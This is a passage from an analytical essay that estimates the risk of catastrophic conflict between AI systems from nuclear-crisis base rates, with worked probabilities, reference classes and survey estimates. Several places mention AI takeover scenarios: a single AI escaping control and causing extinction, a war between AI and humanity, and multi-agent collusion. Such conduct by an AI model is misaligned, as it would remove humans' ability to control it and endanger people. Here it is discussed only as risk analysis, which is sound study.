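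A usable figure would need a different kind of game, in which disaster is worse for both sides than some settlement they could reach, and the models are free to propose that settlement, attach conditions to it and check that the other side is complying. The researchers would also need to define the disaster in advance and draw their scenarios from a stated population, such as disputes over computing resources or contracts between AI agents. Jensen and colleagues add that any system in use needs its own test, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour.

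League and Dawson propose a good first step, which is to use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would show where the escalation comes from.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure would take many runs. If 300 independent runs produced no disaster, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a disaster. AI players make this many runs practical, but League and Dawson warn that repeating a biased test makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

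Comparison with human players could help to correct for the artificial setting. Suppose that a game ended in disaster in 10% of runs with AI models and 5% of runs with experienced officials. The setting might have inflated both figures, but if it affected both groups about equally, the two-to-one ratio would still suggest that the models were more dangerous. The main obstacle is running enough human games. With five disasters in 100 games, the true human rate could be from about 1.6% to 11%, so the models might be six times as dangerous as the officials or slightly safer.

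## Turning a nuclear rate into an estimate for AI systems

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would measure how often standoffs between AI systems end in disaster, so a forecaster might borrow a nuclear figure instead. For small probabilities, the yearly chance of nuclear war can be written as

annual probability ≈ *c* × *q* + *f*,

where *c* is the number of crises per year, *q* is the per-crisis probability of war, and *f* is the yearly chance of war from a false alarm or other accident outside any crisis.

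Only *c* × *q* can involve bargaining failure, and it is an upper limit because some crises would end in war by accident. The remainder may be large. In Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken launches, about half of the risk arises in calm periods, when the two governments are not bargaining. AI systems could have false alarms too, but there is no reason to expect them at the same rate as Cold War satellites and radars produced them.

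### A hundred standoffs

Hellman counts one major Cuban crisis in 50 years, so *c* is 0.02 per year. He puts the chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale nuclear war at 1–25%. At the bottom of that range, the annual probability of such a war is 0.02 × 1%, or 0.02%.

Suppose AI systems get into 100 independent standoffs, each with the same 1% chance of catastrophe. The formula for risk over several years works for standoffs too, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

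Both calculations use the same 1%, but their results differ because crises like the Cuban one are rare. At Hellman's rate, a hundred of them would take 5,000 years. If the 100 AI standoffs all happened in one year, a forecaster who used the annual nuclear rate would put that year's risk at 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of about 3,000.

| Chance of catastrophe per standoff | 1 standoff | 10 standoffs | 100 standoffs | 1,000 standoffs |
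|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When the total probability is small, doubling the number of standoffs raises it about as much as doubling the danger of each. In practice, the number of standoffs matters more because forecasters know much less about it. The per-crisis estimates in the nuclear models run from 1% to about 40%, while the number of serious AI standoffs could be zero, if one system dominates all the others, or in the thousands. Choosing Lundgren's figures over Hellman's therefore changes the estimate less than an assumption about frequency that a forecaster may not notice making. If there will be only one or two standoffs, though, the estimate depends almost entirely on the per-standoff figure.

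The number of standoffs and the risk per standoff must also use the same definition of a standoff, because a looser definition counts more standoffs but lowers their average risk. Hellman's 1–25% applies to a confrontation as serious as the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. If only one AI dispute in 100 becomes that serious, 100 disputes contain about one such standoff. At 1% per standoff, the total risk is then about 1%, instead of the 63% that results from counting every dispute.

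### Uncertainty and shared causes

The 63% also assumes that the forecaster knows the chance per standoff to be exactly 1%. Suppose that it is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 43%.

The total falls because the catastrophes are now concentrated in the cases where standoffs are dangerous. In those cases there will probably be more than one, and the extra ones don't raise the chance of having at least one.

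| Belief about the chance per standoff | At least one catastrophe in 100 standoffs | Average number, if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 63% | 1.6 |
| Equally likely to be 0 or 2% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 10% with probability one in ten, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 100% with probability one in 100, otherwise 0 | 1% | 100 |

Every row averages one catastrophe per 100 standoffs. A flaw shared by many copies of one model has the same effect as this kind of uncertainty. Because AI systems are likely to share training methods and data, 63% is probably too high for an average risk of 1%, but the true figure could be almost anywhere below it.

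If one catastrophe sets off others among the remaining standoffs, the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 63%, but the expected number rises.

The same mistake is possible with surveys of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%. Treating those 18 as independent, at 10% each, would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one is likely, because they did not ask the experts for that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

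### Learning after a failure

If people survive the first catastrophe, they may fix the problem that caused it. Suppose they fix it completely, and each of 100 standoffs carries a 1% risk until then. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 63%, because the fix comes after the first, but the average number falls from 1 to 0.63. With a 5% risk per standoff, the average falls from 5 to about 1.

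Learning from near misses helps far more. Suppose one standoff in ten produces a scare and one scare in ten turns into a catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophe is again 1% per standoff. If developers completely fixed the cause after the first scare that ended safely, the chance over 100 standoffs would drop from 63% to 10%.

The nuclear record is unclear about how well governments learn. In the Stanford University handout, Hellman considers whether the one-in-three chance that a provocation over Cuba becomes a major crisis is now too high, since only the first of the three provocations led to one. Both governments may have learned from 1962, but the two later provocations suggest that they had not learned enough. Hellman treats these points as cancelling out and keeps the same figure, which is a guess, though it's hard to see what else the evidence would support.

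Standoffs that end without a catastrophe are also evidence about the risk. Someone who starts out thinking that the risk per standoff is equally likely to be 0 or 2% should, after 100 such standoffs, think there is only a 12% chance that it is 2%. A single catastrophe would raise that chance to 100%.

### Choosing a reference class

The 1% per standoff also depends on which past events the forecaster treats as similar. Nuclear crises are an obvious choice because both sides dread the outcome. But the record of about five serious ones is compatible with any per-crisis probability up to 45%.

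Crises between great powers have a longer record, which includes actual wars. The forecasting notes in Samotsvety (2024) start from two world wars in 100 years, or about an 18% chance per decade. One forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a huge war at about 60% if it does and 25% if it does not. Together these give a 39% chance of a huge war, roughly double the base rate, but the adjustment for AI was a guess.

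Estimating the risk per crisis from the two world wars requires counting the crises. The estimate would be 4% if the great powers had 50 serious crises in that century, and 1% if they had 200. Both wars began when no government had to fear nuclear retaliation, so this reference class probably overstates the risk for parties that expect a conflict to ruin them, though it might suit AI systems that do not fear destruction.

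Some AI disputes may not resemble great-power crises. Kempkey and colleagues point out that research on AI and war deals almost entirely with great powers and neglects civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts involving non-state groups. AI systems that work for companies or armed groups might have more in common with the parties to those conflicts.

Another set of estimates comes from encounters between unequal parties. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, collects classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. The table shows four of these classes, with estimates for the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives.

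| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant, more intelligent species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

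The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Even within one class, the same history can give different answers depending on how the forecaster counts. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff applies the same Jeffreys prior that can turn 77 years without nuclear war into an annual probability. Counting separate inventions gives 0.6%, and counting categories of invention gives 6%. These figures imply about 80 inventions or about seven categories.

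Freitas-Groff also distinguishes the risk per event from the risk over 10 or 50 years, because an invention happens once while an asteroid could strike in any year. The risk from standoffs has to be estimated per event, but most nuclear estimates are per year.

These classes tell us little about bargaining. When humans drove large animals extinct, the animals had no way to offer a deal. The classes suit a confrontation in which one side can overpower the other, such as Goldstein's war between AI and humanity if the AI systems became far stronger. They would also suit a race to AGI if *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is right that such a race, unlike a nuclear standoff, involves no credible second strike.

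For two AI systems of similar strength, crises between great powers seem the least bad reference class, and nuclear crises can serve as a check on how much mutual fear might lower the risk. For very unequal systems, I don't expect either class to help much, and a forecaster should first ask whether there will be a standoff.

### Severity

The chance that a standoff fails has to be estimated separately from the harm a failure would do. Suppose that 100 standoffs each have a 1% chance of failure, and that one AI bargaining failure in 100 kills more than 10 million people. The chance of at least one failure is then 63%, but the chance of one that deadly is only 1%.

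In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the rating scale, the top level also covered human extinction and a worldwide loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments gave only a 0.01–0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold for those forecasts was about 800 million deaths. Because the definitions differ, the gap between the survey and tournament figures is hard to interpret.

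A forecaster can't assume that an AI conflict would be about as severe as a nuclear war. Torges imagines AI systems in a standoff like the Cold War and argues that if they handle it badly, nuclear war is the best case, because later weapons could be far worse. Many other bargaining failures would be much milder than a nuclear war.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores each scenario separately for likelihood and for how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe. Martin rates war as moderately plausible and very severe, and a gradual decay of society as more plausible but less severe. A single combined score would have hidden this difference. The scores are based on intuition and cover only disasters that result mainly from human decisions.

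Severity can also change the probability. A per-standoff probability from disputes over money should not be applied to disputes that could kill millions, because the parties would probably be more cautious, as Powell's formula implies. They might also have much less practice with such disputes, which could raise the probability.

### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to calculate the chance of catastrophic conflict between AI systems from a nuclear rate. Writers instead use the Cuban missile crisis and the Cold War as illustrations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* uses a nuclear probability in an AI forecast, but only to estimate delay. The paper multiplies a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers by a 70% chance that the war would delay advanced AI beyond 2043, which gives a 7% chance of such a delay.

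The highest figure for anything close to conflict between AI systems comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch gives a roughly 50% chance that humanity dies out through the interactions of many AI systems, even if each system obeys its creators and users, and a 15–25% chance that a single AI system escapes control and causes extinction. Both figures are based on personal judgement rather than a model. The 50% also covers much more than bargaining failure, because Critch expects humanity to gradually lose control of the economy, which then kills people through some combination of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict.

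The survey by Saeri and colleagues has a more systematic method. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts gave their estimates, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. On average, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines these to include collusion and cascading failures as well as conflict, so conflict could account for most of the estimated chance or almost none of it.

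A 5% probability spread evenly over five years is about 1% a year, the same as many estimates for nuclear war. The match is a coincidence, since the events, thresholds and methods are all different.

Other estimates cover wars in which people make the decisions, or do not specify a cause. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the personal estimates of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that can replace human labour. AI takeover accounts for 11 percentage points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, account for nine. A war between AI systems could belong to either category.

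A survey of AI safety and governance researchers allows a rough calculation for war between states. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median estimate of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. According to Martin, the researchers assigned about 40% of that risk to war, misuse and "other" combined, and 20% to "other" alone, which leaves about 10% each for war and misuse if the two split the rest evenly. Multiplying the 10% chance of catastrophe by war's 10% share gives about a 1% chance of a catastrophic war that AI made possible or made worse. Multiplying medians is crude, and the researchers rated their own confidence as low.

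That survey had no separate category for conflict between AI systems, although failures between automated systems came up among the "other" scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also uses broad categories, with questions about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity from any source, or directly from AI. An answer to the second question would combine the risk of a war between AI systems with the risk from every other way AI could kill that many people.

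None of these figures separates the number of standoffs from the danger of each, so they can't be used to check the 63%. They do show that informed people take the broader danger seriously.

### Whether a poor base rate is better than none

Freitas-Groff argues for starting from historical rates, even for something unprecedented. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that, with equal skill, people make more realistic forecasts from similar past cases than from the details of the current case. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it. People without one often start with a round number like 1% that means little more than "unlikely", and even a poor historical rate is a better starting point than that.

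One objection is that each side will pick the reference class that suits it. Optimists will cite decades without nuclear war, pessimists will cite the extinction of the mammoth, and they will end up arguing about intuitions again. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise still shows which class someone needs to reach a high or low estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that people use such comparisons to end a discussion, and Freitas-Groff replies that people should use them to start one.

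These replies justify careful use of a base rate, but people tend to repeat a figure like 0.02% a year without its caveats. Base rates have also succeeded mostly in subjects where forecasters could check the results. A poor base rate can do harm if people stop looking for better evidence because they have it, or if they take its decimal places as a sign that the risk is smaller than anyone knows it to be.

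The annual nuclear rate seems worse than nothing for this purpose, because using it means tacitly assuming that AI systems will get into standoffs about as often as states did. The per-crisis figure is more useful because someone who starts from Hellman's 1–25% for a standoff as serious as the missile crisis at least has to say how many such standoffs they expect and why AI systems would handle them better or worse than governments.

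A bad initial estimate matters less if better evidence arrives in time. Suppose one forecaster starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 100 standoffs, and another with a belief equivalent to one in ten. After 300 real standoffs without a catastrophe, their estimates would be 1/400 and 1/310, or 0.25% and 0.32%, so the tenfold disagreement would have almost disappeared. But if a single catastrophe could be irrecoverable, nobody can count on observing 300 harmless standoffs first, and people may have to make the most important decisions using their initial estimates.
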